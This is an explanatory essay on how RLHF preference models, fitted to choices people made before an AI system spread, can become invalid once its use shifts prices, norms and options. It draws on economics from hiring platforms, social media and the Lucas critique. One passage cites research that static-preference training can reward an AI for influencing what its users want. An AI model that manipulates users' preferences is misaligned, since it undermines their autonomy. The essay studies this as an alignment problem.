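# Whether learned preferences still hold once AI has changed society

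## What a preference model records and what it takes for granted

A preference model is a rule that predicts which of several options people would choose or approve. Developers fit it to records of human choices, then use it to train or steer an AI system toward producing more of what people like. One such procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), accounts for part of the way today's chatbots talk. People made the recorded choices under particular conditions, such as the prices they paid, the options open to them, the customs around them and what they expected others to do. If enough people use an AI system, it can change those conditions, and the model may then describe people as they were before the system's release.

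In 2022, an employer on Freelancer.com, a large online marketplace for short contract jobs, had good reason to prefer an applicant whose cover letter dealt with the details of the job. Tailoring a letter took effort, and effort predicted whether the worker would complete the job. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) examined about 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024, using a language model to score how closely letters engaged with the job post. Before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, a letter one standard deviation more tailored raised an applicant's chance of winning the job as much as lowering the bid by 26 dollars, in a market where bids ran from 30 to 250 dollars. Employers needed the clue because applications arrive quickly. Galdin told the Tuck School of Business, in *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, that around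 60 come in within a few minutes.

Then, in April 2023, the platform gave members on its higher-priced plans a button that wrote a tailored cover letter from the job description. Employers could not see who had used it. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) compares the months before and after the launch. The correlation between tailoring and callbacks fell by 52 percent, and the correlation between tailoring and job offers became negative. The tool wrote only 16.8 percent of the letters, although GPT-4, released a month earlier, may have written others. Letters written without the tool also became less effective, so applicants who still tailored their letters by hand benefited less from the work.

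Suppose a developer had trained a letter-writing assistant on the choices the employers made in 2022. The data would have been sound and the model accurate, but the assistant's popularity with applicants would then have removed the employers' reason for those choices.

### From pairwise choices to a trained system

Raters usually see two answers to the same prompt and pick one. To turn the picks into a model, most developers use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, which *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) describes as the default for this work. Each option gets a numerical score $r$, called its reward. The probability that a person prefers option $a$ to option $b$, given the prompt $x$, is

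$$P(a \succ b \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,a)}}{e^{r(x,a)} + e^{r(x,b)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,a) - r(x,b)\big)$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Only the gap between the scores matters; adding five to both changes nothing. Fitting means searching for the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. In practice the computer minimises a loss, the average of $-\log P$ over the options that people picked.

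Suppose 100 employers each compare a tailored letter with a generic one, and 75 pick the tailored letter. The best-fitting score gap is $\ln(75/25) = \ln 3$, about 1.10, because $\sigma(1.10)$ is 0.75. The loss is 0.69 with no gap and 0.56 with a gap of 1.10. A gap of 3, which would mean that 95 percent prefer the tailored letter, raises the loss to 0.80 because it makes the 25 choices of the generic letter very improbable. A neural network fits these gaps for many thousands of texts at once and learns to score texts that nobody has compared. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, calls the formula a useful approximation of human preferences that often works well.

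The fitted scores then steer the system. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides RLHF into four stages: developers fine-tune a language model on example answers, collect comparisons, fit the reward model, and finally adjust the language model so that its answers earn higher scores. A penalty keeps the adjusted model close to the earlier one. (Makers of image generators can use the same recipe, as *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) explains.) If $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the earlier model's probability of giving answer $y$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, the ideal result of the last stage is

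$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

In the letter example, suppose the assistant writes a tailored letter 20 percent of the time before this last stage of training (odds of one to four). With a gap of $\ln 3$ and $\beta = 1$, training multiplies the odds by 3, and the share of tailored letters rises to 43 percent. With a weaker penalty, $\beta = 0.25$, it multiplies the odds by 81, and the share rises to 95 percent. Three in four employers prefer tailored letters, but the system now writes them nearly every time, for every applicant who uses it, and none of the employers in the data had ever hired in a market like that.

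### What the comparisons leave out

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) defines a reward model as a score $r(x,y)$ with two inputs, a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$. The score has no input for the state of society, $s$, so developers actually estimate $r(x,y;s_0)$, where $s_0$ is the society in which the raters lived. More data of the same kind will not show how the score depends on $s$, because $s$ was much the same for all the raters, and developers cannot estimate the effect of a factor that never varies in their sample.

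Prices and the available options both belong to $s$. An employer who takes the better applicant at 20 dollars more might refuse at 60 dollars more. Galdin and Silbert found that the average job post drew 29 applications before ChatGPT and 63 afterwards, and an employer with 63 letters may read them differently or barely read them.

Norms and shared meanings are harder to see. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes (2012), in *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences*, observe that economists regard money as the perfect gift, since the recipient can buy whatever they like, yet few economists give their friends cash at the holidays because it would send the wrong message. A model fitted to records of gifts would learn to avoid cash, and would be right for as long as cash kept that meaning.

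People's preferences among the same options can change with their beliefs about what others are doing. *Labor market signals* (2026) reports that recruiters who learned that applicants were using language models valued good human-written letters more.

Alignment researchers have criticised the missing input from several sides. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) argues that existing methods, by assuming static preferences, can reward an AI for influencing its users. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) warns against aligning a system to a snapshot, and *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) says that reward-based alignment treats preferences as "asocial", among other things. Much of this worry is about an AI that influences what its user wants, whereas the circumstances of the employers at Freelancer.com changed without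 anyone influencing them in that way.

### Fundamental and conditional preferences

A fundamental preference ranks outcomes by what a person values in them. A conditional preference ranks actions or goods, and holds under particular prices, options and expectations about others. Galdin and Silbert's estimates come close to separating the two in dollars. They built a model of the market in which able workers find it less costly to write a good letter and employers infer ability from the letters they read. On their estimates, employers would pay 52.16 dollars for one standard deviation more ability, and the correlation between tailoring and ability was 0.55. Multiply the two and the result is about 29 dollars, not far from the 26 that they had measured directly from hiring decisions. This is a rough check, because their model treats employers' beliefs more flexibly and takes bids into account,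 but it gives a fair idea of where the preference for tailored letters came from:

$$\text{value of tailoring} \approx \text{value of ability} \times \text{what tailoring reveals about ability}$$

AI changes the last term. If that term fell to zero, the employer should pay nothing for tailoring but care about ability as much as before. Employers' later behaviour fits this reading. Cui and colleagues found that the correlation between callbacks and workers' reputation scores, which summarise past work on the platform, rose by 22 percent after the tool's launch.

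However, the $52.16 figure comes entirely from data gathered before ChatGPT, so its stability is an assumption. Galdin and Silbert acknowledge that language models may change which tasks employers outsource. An employer who can get a working website from an AI may not pay much for any coder's ability. The preference for ability is more fundamental than the preference for cover letters, but it still depends on needing a coder to get the finished website. Anyone who models preferences has to trace the reasons for them back to something the AI in question won't change, and how far back that is depends on the AI.

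Institutions can also change what people want, as the economist Samuel Bowles argued in his survey *Endogenous Preferences* (1998). He defines preferences broadly, as reasons for behaviour, meaning whatever in a person, together with their beliefs and capacities, accounts for what they do in a given situation. These reasons include habits, values and the way someone interprets the situation. A market or a workplace can alter behaviour just by changing incentives, but it has changed preferences only if the new motive stays with the person in other settings.

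In their later paper, Bowles and Polanía-Reyes call the two kinds of preference state-dependent and endogenous. State-dependent preferences vary with the situation. People have a repertoire of motives, some generous and some selfish, and the situation influences which ones they act on. Institutions form endogenous preferences over time by affecting how people acquire tastes and norms, usually in youth and with effects that can last for decades. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes use their own diet as an example, since they eat far more pasta living in Italy than they used to. Their taste for pasta is state-dependent if they go back to arepas in Bogotá and potatoes in Santa Fe, but endogenous if they keep eating pasta there.

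At least in principle, researchers can run the same check on AI by removing the system and seeing whether the old choices return. An employer who stopped trusting cover letters might trust them again if everyone had to write by hand, but a generation that grew up without writing letters might see no point in them.

Bowles has a small model of this slower process. Each member of a population holds trait X or trait Y, and $p$ is the share holding X. New members copy a trait partly because it pays and partly because it is common. If both influences have equal weight, and conformity favours whichever trait more than half the population holds, the shares settle where

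$$p - \tfrac{1}{2} = \text{payoff advantage of Y over X}$$

The advantage can depend on $p$. In a made-up example where it equals $2p - 1.2$, the shares settle at $p = 0.7$, so 70 percent hold X even though Y has the higher payoff. If a new technology then adds 0.2 to the payoff of Y, the advantage becomes $2p - 1$ and the shares settle at $p = 0.5$. Pairwise comparisons would show a 70 to 30 split before the change and an even split some years later, even if no adult had changed preferences, because the young learned different ones.

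There is less evidence that institutions slowly reshape fundamental preferences than that situations quickly change conditional ones. Of the fifty experiments on incentives that Bowles and Polanía-Reyes reviewed, 18 percent were consistent with a change in how people learn preferences, but laboratory sessions are poorly suited to observing a process that takes decades. Bowles conceded in 1998 that little of the evidence would convince a confirmed sceptic. The distinction still makes a large practical difference for a preference model. A developer who has measured the fundamental preference can work out the new conditional one if the situation drives the change, but not if institutions have reshaped the fundamental preference, because the old measurement is then out of date too.

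### The Lucas critique

Economists ran into a version of this problem half a century ago. Governments were using statistical models fitted to past data to compare policies they had not yet tried. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Robert Lucas argued that such comparisons were invalid. The equations in these models summarise people's decision rules, which depend on what people expect, including what they expect the government to do. A new policy changes those expectations, which changes the rules and therefore the equations.

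In symbols, the models had the form

$$y_{t+1} = F(y_t, x_t, \theta, \varepsilon_t)$$

where $y$ is the state of the economy, $x$ the policy, $\varepsilon$ a random shock and $\theta$ the parameters estimated from history. Standard practice was to try out different values of $x$ while holding $\theta$ fixed. Lucas replaced $\theta$ with $\theta(\lambda)$, where $\lambda$ describes the rule by which the government sets its policy.

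Lucas's example of an investment tax credit shows how much this can matter. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated how firms respond to tax changes, implicitly assuming that firms take every change to be permanent. But a credit meant to fight recessions is temporary, and a firm that expects to lose it next year has a strong reason to buy equipment now. Lucas considered a credit that stays off for five years on average and then on for one. He calculated that switching it on would raise investment about 4.5 times as much as the permanent-change method implied. The credit is the same size in both calculations, so the difference comes entirely from what firms expect to happen next year. He offered the figure as an order of magnitude, since the calculation assumes that firms adjust completely within a year.

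Lucas also argued that forecasting well does not show that a model can predict the effects of a policy change. Forecasting under an unchanged policy only requires $\theta$ to stay roughly constant. In his version of the Phillips curve, the supposed trade-off between inflation and output, the relation in the data is stable as long as average inflation stays the same. A government that tried to exploit the relation with permanently higher inflation would gain no output, because sellers would come to expect the higher prices.

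For a preference model the analogous claim runs as follows. The recorded choices were people's responses to their conditions. Once an AI system is in wide use, its behaviour is among those conditions, so the scores fitted before release can be wrong after it. Good test results are no defence here either. Developers check a preference model on comparisons that they held back from training, and those come from the same society $s_0$ as the rest. (Performative prediction, the study of predictions that change the thing they predict, puts this loop into mathematics.)

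The analogy is inexact because a tax law reaches everyone at once, whereas an assistant with a few hundred users leaves society unchanged. The critique therefore applies more strongly as more people use the assistant. Lucas also expected some parameters, such as people's willingness to shift work from one year to another, to hold fairly steady because they reflect technology and taste. Similarly, a preference for correct arithmetic over incorrect arithmetic will presumably persist however much AI changes society.

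His mechanism was also narrower than the one at issue here, because it worked only through expectations. *The Importance of Social and Government Learning in Ex Ante Policy Evaluation* (Castañeda and Guerrero, 2019) describes three ways a policy can change decision rules, using a fuel tax as the example. Drivers may take the tax as a sign of hard times and save more. They may start to care about the environment and want to burn less fuel. Or resentment may spread from person to person until it becomes a boycott. In each case fuel use falls more than the price alone would explain, and the extra drop could not be predicted from data collected before the tax. It is difficult in practice to tell a changed belief from a changed preference, and legal scholars have long argued over which of the two a new law produces.

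Lucas thought forecasters could still predict how people would respond to a policy if both shared a view of what the policy was. That condition was poorly met on Freelancer.com, because employers could not tell which letters came from the tool. Cui and colleagues found that experienced employers discounted tailoring more than inexperienced ones did, possibly because they knew what applicants were usually like and noticed that something had changed.

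### When a model invalidates itself

A preference model is self-invalidating if its use changes conditions so that people's preferences no longer match it. A model that becomes outdated because fashions changed does not qualify. Either of two tests can reveal the mismatch. The prediction test compares the model's predicted choices with the choices people make once the AI is in use. The decision test checks whether the model's recommended action is still the best one available, judged by people's fundamental preferences under the new conditions. Bowles had both failures in mind in 1998 when he wrote that economists who ignore the effect of institutions on preferences can neither predict accurately nor evaluate coherently.

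A model can fail either test and still pass the other. Suppose a platform fits a preference model to employers' choices, then uses it to train an AI that writes applicants' letters and to recommend applicants to employers. In this invented example, one applicant sends a tailored letter and asks for $120, while another sends a generic letter and asks for $110. The employer values a finished job at $200 and pays only on completion.

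| | Before release | Some applicants use the letter-writer | Nearly all use it, and employers have not noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the tailored applicant finishes | 80% | 75% | 70% |
| Chance that the generic applicant finishes | 60% | 65% | 70% |
| Expected gain from the tailored applicant (dollars) | 64 | 60 | 56 |
| Expected gain from the generic applicant (dollars) | 54 | 58.5 | 63 |
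| Employers who choose the tailored applicant | 75% | 55% | 75% |
| Model's prediction of that share | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Model's recommendation | Tailored | Tailored | Tailored |

When some applicants use the letter-writer, the model's predictions are off by 20 percentage points, but its recommendation is still correct. When nearly all applicants use it, tailored letters no longer indicate who will finish the job, but employers keep choosing them out of habit. The model's predictions are then perfect, yet employers who follow its recommendation lose an average of $7 each.

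The remedies also differ. Collecting new comparisons would fix the model in the middle column, lowering the fitted gap from 1.10 to about 0.20, but in the last column it would give 1.10 again. Detecting the error there requires records of which jobs were finished, and a developer who collects only choices does not have them.

A model fitted to the choices made on Freelancer.com in 2022 would have failed the prediction test, because the link between tailoring and callbacks later weakened so much. It would probably have done badly on the decision test too, since Galdin and Silbert found that tailoring no longer predicted whether a hired worker would complete the job after language models spread. In their simulation of a market where letters carried no information, employers hired the ablest fifth of workers 19 percent less often and the least able fifth 14 percent more often. Workers as a group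 lost 4 percent of their surplus, the gain they make from trading on the platform. Employers gained very slightly, because lower wages made up for weaker hires. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring or job completion in the five months after the tool's launch. A platform that checked only whether its employers were worse off would probably have missed any harm to workers.

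## Checking how new prices and options change what people choose

A developer can look for some of these problems before release. The developer first lists what would take more or less money, time or effort because of the AI system. The list also includes the substitutes the system would offer for what people choose now, and the outside options, meaning what happens to someone who takes nothing on offer. The developer then goes back to the recorded choices and asks which of them would be different if an item on the list changed.

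For an assistant that writes cover letters on a platform like Freelancer.com, a few lines of the exercise might look like this:

| Recorded choice | What wide use of AI would change | Would the choice change? |
|---|---|---|
| An employer picks a tailored letter over a generic one | Tailoring takes almost no effort | Yes, because the effort made the letter informative |
| An employer picks a $90 bid over a $110 bid from an equally good coder | AI can write some of the code | The cheaper bid still wins, but the employer may hire nobody |
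| An applicant sends the assistant's letter instead of writing one | Most rivals send tailored letters too | Perhaps not, though the applicant gets less out of it |
| An employer picks code that runs over code that crashes | Nothing relevant | No |

Existing data can be used to check some of these rows. Bids on the platform varied a good deal, so the records show how employers respond to price, at least within the range of bids they saw. The records can't be used to check the first row, so the developer has to run a trial or ask people to imagine a market where tailoring costs nothing.

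The second row shows a gap in the usual data. Because a Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two scores, comparisons don't show whether either option is better than having neither. Raters could provide that information if the developer let them answer "neither", but their answers would still depend on what having neither was like at the time.

### The outside-option error

How much someone loses by going without a product can depend on how many other people have it. A student who quits TikTok while her friends stay loses the videos and some of what her friends talk about, but if the whole campus quits, she loses only the videos. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, measured this difference in experiments with US college students. They argue that economists usually make the wrong comparison when they value a product. The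 standard estimate compares having the product with going without it while everyone else keeps using it, which cannot show whether people are better off because the product exists.

Let $u_i(x, X)$ be person $i$'s utility in dollars, where $x$ is 1 if the person uses the product and 0 if not, and $X$ is the share of other people who use it. The price is $p$, and a world where nobody uses the product counts as zero, so $u_i(0,0)=0$. For a user, the two measures are

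$$\text{individual surplus} = u_i(1,X) - p - u_i(0,X)$$

$$\text{product market surplus} = u_i(1,X) - p - u_i(0,0) = u_i(1,X) - p$$

Individual surplus minus product market surplus is $-u_i(0,X)$. If being left out hurts, $u_i(0,X)$ is negative, and individual surplus overstates the benefit by the amount of that hurt. A user with positive individual surplus but negative product market surplus is in what the economists call a product market trap. It makes sense for the user to keep using the product, but they would prefer that it did not exist.

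Bursztyn and colleagues measured both quantities in 2023 by asking students a series of either-or questions, such as whether they would deactivate an account for four weeks for 60 dollars. Each answer narrowed the range of possible values until it was 20 dollars wide. A computer then drew the real offer at random, and a student chosen for the study who had been willing to accept less would receive the full amount. Students therefore gained nothing by exaggerating how much they needed to be paid, and they risked missing an offer they would have accepted.

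In the first step, students said how much they would need to be paid to quit while everyone else stayed. In the second, they said how much they would need if the researchers had asked all participating students at their university to quit for pay as well. In the third, one student chose for the whole group whether to leave things as they were or have every participant deactivate together. The researchers would pay each of the others just enough to make up for the loss, so that the student could choose based on their own interests. Anyone who preferred joint deactivation for no money then said how large a payment they would give up to get it.

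| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Average payment users needed to quit alone | $55 | $47 |
| The same, when others were asked to quit too | $39 | $37 |
| Average amount users would pay for everyone to quit | $24 | $6 |
| Users who needed a payment to quit alone | 92% | 86% |
| Users who would pay for everyone to quit | 60% | 46% |

At face value, the TikTok averages imply that $u(0,X)$ is $-24-55=-79$ dollars. That means a student would be 79 dollars worse off as the only one without TikTok for four weeks than on a campus where no one had it. The Instagram result is weaker, since the median user would still have needed to be paid about 10 dollars to agree to everyone quitting.

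The fall from 55 to 39 dollars shows that TikTok is worth more to a student when others use it. But the average student still wanted 39 dollars to leave a half-empty platform. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that some people may enjoy being among the few with access, and warn that helping students coordinate on lower use might not be enough to free them from the trap.

The researchers ran nearly the same procedure on navigation apps such as Google Maps and Waze, which people can give up without being left out socially, to test whether students simply dislike technology companies or other people's phones. The value of the apps fell when the question was about everyone losing them, but it stayed large and positive. Among students who said they would prefer a world without their platform, the most common reason for still using it was fear of missing out, at 76 percent for Instagram and 40 percent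 for TikTok.

The size of the effect is much less certain than its existence. Only 57 percent of the TikTok users and 46 percent of the Instagram users agreed to take part, and those who refused probably valued the platforms more. Among Instagram users, 39 percent of those who refused said they would rather live in a world without it, against 57 percent of those who agreed. The negative averages may therefore not hold for all students, although a sizeable minority of those who refused apparently also use a platform they would rather did not exist. Joint deactivation also never took place, because the researchers had made it conditional on recruiting two-thirds of a university's students and never came close. Students in the Instagram experiment had put the chance that it would happen at 45 percent on average.

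The answers also depended on how the question was asked. Among TikTok users, 60 percent would pay for a four-week shutdown among participants, but only 33 percent said they would prefer a world without TikTok. For Instagram, 46 percent would pay for the shutdown and 57 percent would prefer a world without the platform. One question concerns a month on one campus and the other a permanent change to the whole world, but anyone using them to rank the two platforms by harm would get opposite rankings. The difference in scales seems a smaller worry. Students could not state a negative price for quitting alone, since anyone can do that for free. If every student who needed no payment had been willing to pay 210 dollars to quit, the averages for quitting alone would still be positive, at 38 dollars for TikTok and 19 for Instagram.

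In *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) found that the average amount students would pay for a TikTok shutdown rose from 24 to 43 dollars when non-users were included. They also point out that a company can raise demand by making life worse for people who stay away. A preference model fitted to records of who keeps an account would learn to value that as highly as a better product, because both raise individual surplus. The model could predict choices very well and still make bad recommendations, as with the habit-bound employers in the earlier example. An AI letter-writer could put applicants in a similar position, where each needs it because the others have it.

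### Valuations that favour the current arrangement

Even when people are asked about the right alternative, their answers depend on what they already have. Willingness to pay is the most a person would give to get something, and willingness to accept is the least they would take to give it up. In *A new meta-analysis on the WTP/WTA disparity*, Tunçel and Hammitt (2014) reviewed studies that measured both for the same good and found that willingness to accept was, overall, more than three times willingness to pay. The gap was smaller for ordinary private goods than for public goods and things without a market, and the use of hypothetical questions did not fully explain the gap.

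Chapman, Dean and colleagues (2023), in *Willingness to Accept, Willingness to Pay, and Loss Aversion*, asked 4,000 US adults how much they would pay for lotteries and how much they would accept to give them up. They found that the two valuations were at best weakly correlated across people, so a developer who knows one cannot calculate the other by multiplying by a fixed ratio.

The gap matters when a change helps some people and harms others. Economists often judge such changes by a test that Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed in 1939. *Kaldor-Hicks compensation*, an entry in The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law, explains that a change passes if the gainers could fully compensate the losers and still be better off, even if no compensation is paid.

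Suppose two colleagues share a weekly meeting. One wants an AI note-taker there and the other dislikes being recorded. The first would pay $60 for the note-taker but, once it was in use, would demand $90 to give it up. The second would demand $80 to allow it but would pay only $50 to get rid of it later.

Before the note-taker arrives, the gainer would pay 60 dollars for it, which is less than the 80 the other colleague would need to accept it, so the change fails the test. Afterwards, the 50 dollars offered for removing it is less than the 90 its owner would need to give it up, so the reversal fails too. A survey in the week before would favour keeping the meeting as it was, and one a month later would favour keeping the note-taker. People's reluctance to give up an AI system after its release is therefore weak evidence that releasing it was a good idea.

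Comparing the same kind of valuation for both colleagues would favour the note-taker, by 60 to 50 or by 90 to 80. But neither comparison matches a bargain the two could strike, because from either starting point one has to buy the other out. Hammitt (2015), in *Implications of the WTP–WTA Disparity for Benefit–Cost Analysis*, treats such conflicts as an old ambiguity in the Kaldor–Hicks test that is more likely to matter when willingness to pay and willingness to accept differ widely.

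### When a change and its reversal both pass

The economist Tibor Scitovsky had found the opposite problem in 1941. A change can pass the Kaldor–Hicks test, and once it has happened, changing back can pass too. The legal philosopher Jules Coleman later built a small example, which Just, Schmitz and Zerbe retell with wheat and cotton in *Scitovsky Reversals and Practical Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2012). Both people in the example would rather have one unit of each good than two units of either.

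| | Arrangement A | Arrangement B |
|---|---|---|
| Mr. 1 | 2 wheat | 1 wheat |
| Ms. 2 | 1 cotton | 2 cotton |

Moving from A to B takes a unit of wheat from Mr. 1 and gives Ms. 2 a unit of cotton, which she could hand to him. He would then have one unit of each, which he prefers to his original two units of wheat, and she would still have the one unit of cotton she started with, so the move passes the test. Moving back to A gives Mr. 1 an extra unit of wheat, which he could hand to Ms. 2. She would then have one unit of each, which she prefers to two units of cotton, and he would still have the one unit of wheat he had in B. The reversal also passes, so a planner who followed the test could switch between A and B forever.

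The note-taker numbers help to show when this can happen. Write $P_i$ for what person $i$ would pay for the change, as a negative number if the person needs compensation, and $D_i$ for what person $i$ would demand to give it up, as a negative number if the person would pay to be rid of it. The change passes if the $P_i$ add up to more than zero, and the reversal passes if the $D_i$ add up to less than zero. In the meeting,

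$$\sum P_i = 60 - 80 = -20, \qquad \sum D_i = 90 - 50 = 40$$

and both tests fail. For both to pass, the first sum would have to be positive and the second negative. But if everyone demands at least as much to give a thing up as they would pay to get it, each $D_i$ is at least as large as the matching $P_i$, and the second sum can never be smaller than the first. Just and colleagues use this argument to show that, when the economy's productive capacity stays the same, a double pass requires an inferior good, meaning one that people want less of as they get richer. Since people usually demand more than they would pay, a developer who collects valuations should expect deadlocks like the one over the note-taker more often than double passes. *Scitovsky reversals in benefit-cost analysis with normal goods* adds that empirical studies rarely if ever run into Scitovsky's paradox.

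Just and colleagues describe one other way a double pass can happen, which is when a new technology lets society produce more of one thing but less of another. They consider this unusual, because a new technology normally adds to what was possible before. That may be less true of AI than of most technologies. On Freelancer.com, for example, once tailored letters took little effort to write, no one could learn from them what they had revealed when they took more effort.

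Scitovsky's remedy was to run the test in both directions and call a change an improvement only if it passes and its reversal fails. To apply this, a developer would have to collect valuations from people living under each arrangement. For the note-taker, the two-way test would be inconclusive, which at least reflects those four numbers accurately.

### What people would want in return for giving up AI

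The economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Avinash Collis have long used willingness to accept to value free online services, and they have now applied it to chatbots. For *What is Generative AI Worth?* (2026), they and their colleagues surveyed 1,491 American users in July 2025 and 1,908 in March 2026. They asked each person whether they would give up all such tools for a month in return for a single amount, drawn at random from seven between 1 and 500 dollars, but did not require anyone to follow through.

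To turn the yes-or-no answers into a price, the economists fitted the share of people who accept an offer of $q$ dollars as

$$P(\text{accept}) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta \ln q)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry formula. The median is the offer that half would accept, $e^{-\alpha/\beta}$. The mean is the area under the curve of refusals, from zero up to 500 dollars.

The mean rose from $98 a month in 2025 to $124.50 in 2026. The median in 2026 was only $11.48, so half of the users would have given up every chatbot for a month for that amount or less, while 12 percent turned down even $500. (For 2025, the paper gives the median as $3.39 in one place and $2.27 in another.) The calculation stops at $500, so the mean leaves out anything more that those people would have demanded. Multiplying the means by the estimated number of adult users, which grew from 99 to 115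 million, gives a total of $116 billion a year in 2025 and $172 billion in 2026.

The increase is fair evidence that people who use AI now want more money to go without it. Hypothetical questions tend to distort the amounts people give, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues expect any distortion to be similar in both surveys, so the change is more informative than either number alone.

It is harder to learn why the figure rose. The question measures individual surplus, $u(1,X)-p-u(0,X)$, for a person who quits while everyone else keeps their chatbot. If prices stayed the same, the extra $26.50 could mean that the tools had become that much more useful. It could equally mean that doing without them had become that much worse, for instance because colleagues now work faster with AI and managers expect everyone to keep up. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find the increase unsurprising given how much the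 models had improved, and this improvement surely explains part of it. They also found that people who used AI at work valued it more than others did, which fits either explanation.

The two surveys also sampled different people. Some of the users in March 2026 had not been users the previous July, and if newcomers care less about AI than early adopters, the increase among longstanding users was larger than the increase in the average. Some people may also have let a skill lapse and now need help with something they used to do alone. Comparing the two averages cannot separate these effects, let alone show that anyone's fundamental preferences changed.

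Likewise, the $172 billion adds up what each person would want for being the only one to give up generative AI, so it doesn't estimate what Americans would lose if nobody had it. The same sum for TikTok would have been positive among students who, on average, would have paid for everyone to leave. AI might well resemble the maps apps more than TikTok, and for many uses it probably does. Finding out would require a question in which everyone at the respondent's workplace or school also loses access, and neither survey included one.

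### Prices that change what an act means

A price can discourage people from doing something, but it can also change how they understand what they are paying for. In 1998 the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where parents sometimes came late and a teacher had to wait with the children. They counted late arrivals for four weeks. Then six of the centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels for any parent more than ten minutes late, a small amount next to the monthly fee of about 1,400. Late arrivals at those centres rose and settled at roughly twice their earlier level, while there was no such rise at the four centres without a fine. When the six centres dropped the fine twelve weeks later, parents kept arriving late at the higher rate for the remaining four weeks of the study.

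*A Fine Is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) offers two explanations for how the fine affected parents. They may have seen the teacher's waiting as a favour they should not abuse, until the fine turned it into a service they could buy. Or they may have feared some unspecified consequence for being late, such as trouble with the centre, and learned from the fine that the worst outcome was paying 10 shekels. Either could explain why the lateness continued after the fine was removed, since parents would not easily forget what they had learned, and a custom that enough people have dropped may not recover by itself. Removing the fine therefore could not show whether parents' beliefs or their motives had changed.

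Economic models usually assume that incentives and other motives work independently of each other, so that a fine has the same effect on a conscientious parent as on a careless one. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes call this the separability assumption and collected evidence that it often fails. They distinguish a marginal effect, which grows with the size of the payment, from a categorical effect, which comes from there being a payment at all. In a simple version for a fine of $f$ shekels,

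$$\text{late arrivals} = a - bf + c \cdot \mathbf{1}[f>0]$$

where $a$ is the number without a fine, $b$ is the ordinary deterrent effect per shekel, and $c$ is the jump in lateness once any fine exists. With the invented values $a=8$, $b=0.2$ and $c=10$, a fine of 10 shekels doubles late arrivals from 8 to 16, while a fine of 60 cuts them to 6. A small fine can be worse than none even where a large one works.

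Later cases show several ways in which payments weaken other motives. In December 2001 the Boston Fire Department replaced unlimited paid sick leave with a limit of fifteen days and docked the pay of anyone who went over it. Ten times as many firefighters called in sick on Christmas and New Year's Day as the year before. The commissioner cancelled their holiday bonuses, and over the following year they claimed 13,431 sick days, up from 6,432. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes think many of them were angry at the new system. Their survey also describes a more general problem, that incentives can backfire by revealing what the person who set them thinks of the people they apply to. In another case, children under two who had been happily fetching things for an adult helped 40 percent less often after the adult rewarded them with a toy. Anger cannot explain this, because a reward is not an insult, so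 the toy probably changed what helping meant to them.

Payments sometimes strengthen other motives, though Bowles and Polanía-Reyes found this less often. Their examples include experiments in which group members each decided how much to contribute to a common pot. When members could spend their own money to fine those who gave little, the fines sometimes reinforced cooperation. Paying to fine a peer can show that others care about the shared effort, whereas an employer's fine may look like distrust.

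An AI system can put a price on something that had none. For example, a scheduling assistant might start automatically charging for late cancellations among people who used to apologise to each other. A preference model fitted to their earlier choices has no data on fees, and the usual assumption that people cancel less when it costs more could lead it to predict fewer cancellations when the fee actually causes more. Testing fees of 5, 10 and 20 dollars and fitting a line to the results would not be enough, because the line would miss the jump between no fee and the smallest one. The developer's trial needs a group that pays nothing, and it should continue for some time after the fees end.

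## Checking how new social norms change what people choose

The fine at the Haifa day-care centres weakened a custom by putting a price on breaking it. Customs can also weaken without a fine, because people keep many of them only as long as they think others do. Suppose office staff write their thank-you notes by hand. Few enjoy it, but they would be embarrassed to send a chatbot's note while everyone else wrote by hand. If most start using chatbots and nobody minds, the rest will probably switch too. A preference model fitted to the earlier notes would still give handwriting a high score.

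### Preferences that depend on what others do and expect

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri (2006), in *The Rules We Live By*, defines a social norm by the expectations of the people who follow it. A rule is a social norm in a population if enough people know that it applies to a certain type of situation and prefer to follow it there on two conditions. They must believe that enough others follow it, which is an empirical expectation, and that enough others expect them to follow it, which is a normative expectation. Some people also need to believe that others might reward or punish them. How many others are "enough" differs from person to person. In a simplified form, person $i$ prefers to follow the rule only if

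$$f_i \ge \tau_i \quad \text{and} \quad n_i \ge \nu_i$$

where $f_i$ is the share of people who follow the rule, as far as $i$ can tell, $n_i$ is the share who expect $i$ to follow it, again in $i$'s estimate, and $\tau_i$ and $\nu_i$ are the smallest shares that would satisfy $i$.

Such a preference is hard to recognise from choices alone. For example, two players might each decide whether to cooperate in a game. Each gets 3 dollars if both cooperate and 1 dollar if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player gets nothing and the other gets 4 dollars. Someone who cares only about the money always defects, while a pure altruist always cooperates. A norm follower cooperates if she expects the other player to cooperate and to think that she should, and otherwise defects. In a group where everyone cooperates, a preference model would learn the same scores from the norm follower as from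 the altruist. The model would be wrong about the norm follower as soon as she stopped expecting others to cooperate.

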